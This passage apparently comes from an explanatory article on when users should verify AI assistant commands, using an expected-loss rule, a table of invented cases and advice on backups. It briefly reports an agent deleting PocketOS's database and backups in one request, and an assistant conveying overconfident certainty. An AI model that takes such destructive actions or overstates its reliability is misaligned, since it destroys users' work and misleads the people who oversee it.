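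Backups work even when the confidence signals and the user are both wrong. They have to be stored where the agent can't access them, since PocketOS lost its backups in the same request as its database. The user also needs to have tested restoring them. After a mistaken deletion, a user with a good backup loses only the work done since the last copy and the time it takes to notice the loss and restore the files. Actions that a backup can't reverse, such as sending an email, need a check beforehand.

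### When a check is worth the time

Checking every command would use up much of the time that an assistant saves. A check is worthwhile, on average, if

chance of error × chance that the check catches it × loss > cost of the check.

Suppose a command has a 2% chance of destroying ten hours (600 minutes) of work. The expected loss is 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes, so a check that would certainly catch the error is worth up to 12 minutes, and one that would catch only half of such errors is worth up to six. Checks can also lead people to reject good commands, as the obstacles in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues seem to have done, and those rejections should count against the check.

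The table applies the rule to some invented cases, assuming that the check always catches the error.

| Command | Chance of error | Loss | Longest worthwhile check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a display setting | 20% | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Delete files that have a backup | 2% | 15 minutes | 18 seconds |
| Delete files that have no backup | 2% | 10 hours | 12 minutes |
| Change a live customer database | 0.1% | 1,000 hours | 1 hour |

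Users should spend an hour checking the most reliable command in the table but only a minute checking the least reliable, so they can't rely on a confidence figure alone to decide when to check. Even if an assistant's stated 99.9% confidence in the database command were perfectly calibrated, the user should still check it.

Overconfidence makes users underestimate how much time a check is worth. If the real chance of error in the third case is 2% but the user believes an assistant that implies 0.5%, a check will seem worth at most three minutes instead of 12. A record of how often similar commands have failed is a better guide to the risk than the assistant's tone, though it will leave out the failures nobody noticed.

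The loss is also easy to underestimate. For a silent failure, it includes all the harm done before someone discovers the mistake, such as months with malware on the Mac. Losses that a person or company couldn't survive justify more checking than the formula implies, because averages are a poor guide to them.

The user can also apply the rule to decide when to stop checking. Suppose they preview the deletion of files that have no backup, and the preview, which catches 90% of errors, shows nothing wrong. The chance of error falls from 2% to about 0.2%, and the expected loss falls from 12 minutes to just over one. A second check is then worth doing only if it takes about a minute or less.
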